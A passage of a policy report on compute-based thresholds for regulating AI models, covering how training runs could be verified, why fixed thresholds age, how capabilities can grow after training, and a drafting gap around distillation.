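Developers object that checking those runs would expose trade secrets, since competitors could learn a good deal from the size of a model and its training data. Regulators can partly address this by asking for less detail. The Commission, for example, requires the total to only two significant figures, plus a description of the method. Researchers have also proposed that inspectors rerun parts of a declared training run and check that the results match, or that developers supply a cryptographic proof. The inspectors would not need to publish anything, though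 a company may still distrust inspectors from a rival's country.

### A line that ages, and gains after training

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. If a new method cut the requirement to a tenth, a run that now needs 5,000 chips for 90 days would need 500, which would fit in five containers. To keep covering models with the same abilities, regulators would have to lower the threshold so far that they could no longer find the sites.

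Cheaper and more plentiful chips create pressure to raise a fixed compute threshold, because more and more ordinary models cross it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A regulator who wants to supervise only a few companies would raise the threshold, while one who worries about what a small group could build would lower it.

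The European Commission can revise its compute limit without a new law, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews. But the European experience suggests that the power to revise a limit does not ensure that anyone will use it. Treaty members could instead agree on a formula, such as a tenth of the largest training run declared the year before. That would keep the number of companies covered small without a new negotiation, but it would not help with dangerous models that need little compute.

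The third objection is that a model can gain abilities after training. Developers can let it reason for longer, have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or connect it to other software. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass. A model that makes repeated attempts might reach the same capability with only 10²⁴, which is a hundred times less and far below the European line.

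Defenders of compute limits mostly accept this and treat the line as a first screen for deciding which models regulators should test. Ansari also reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and found that companies already operate the basic technology for 15. But none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, which would be the most worrying case for a treaty.

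A delegation can still narrow some of the gaps by drafting carefully. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, a developer that trains a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, need not count the compute that went into the larger one. A lawyer who had never heard of distillation would have no reason to notice the omission, but if an adviser explained it to her, she could propose a sentence that counts the compute for both models.
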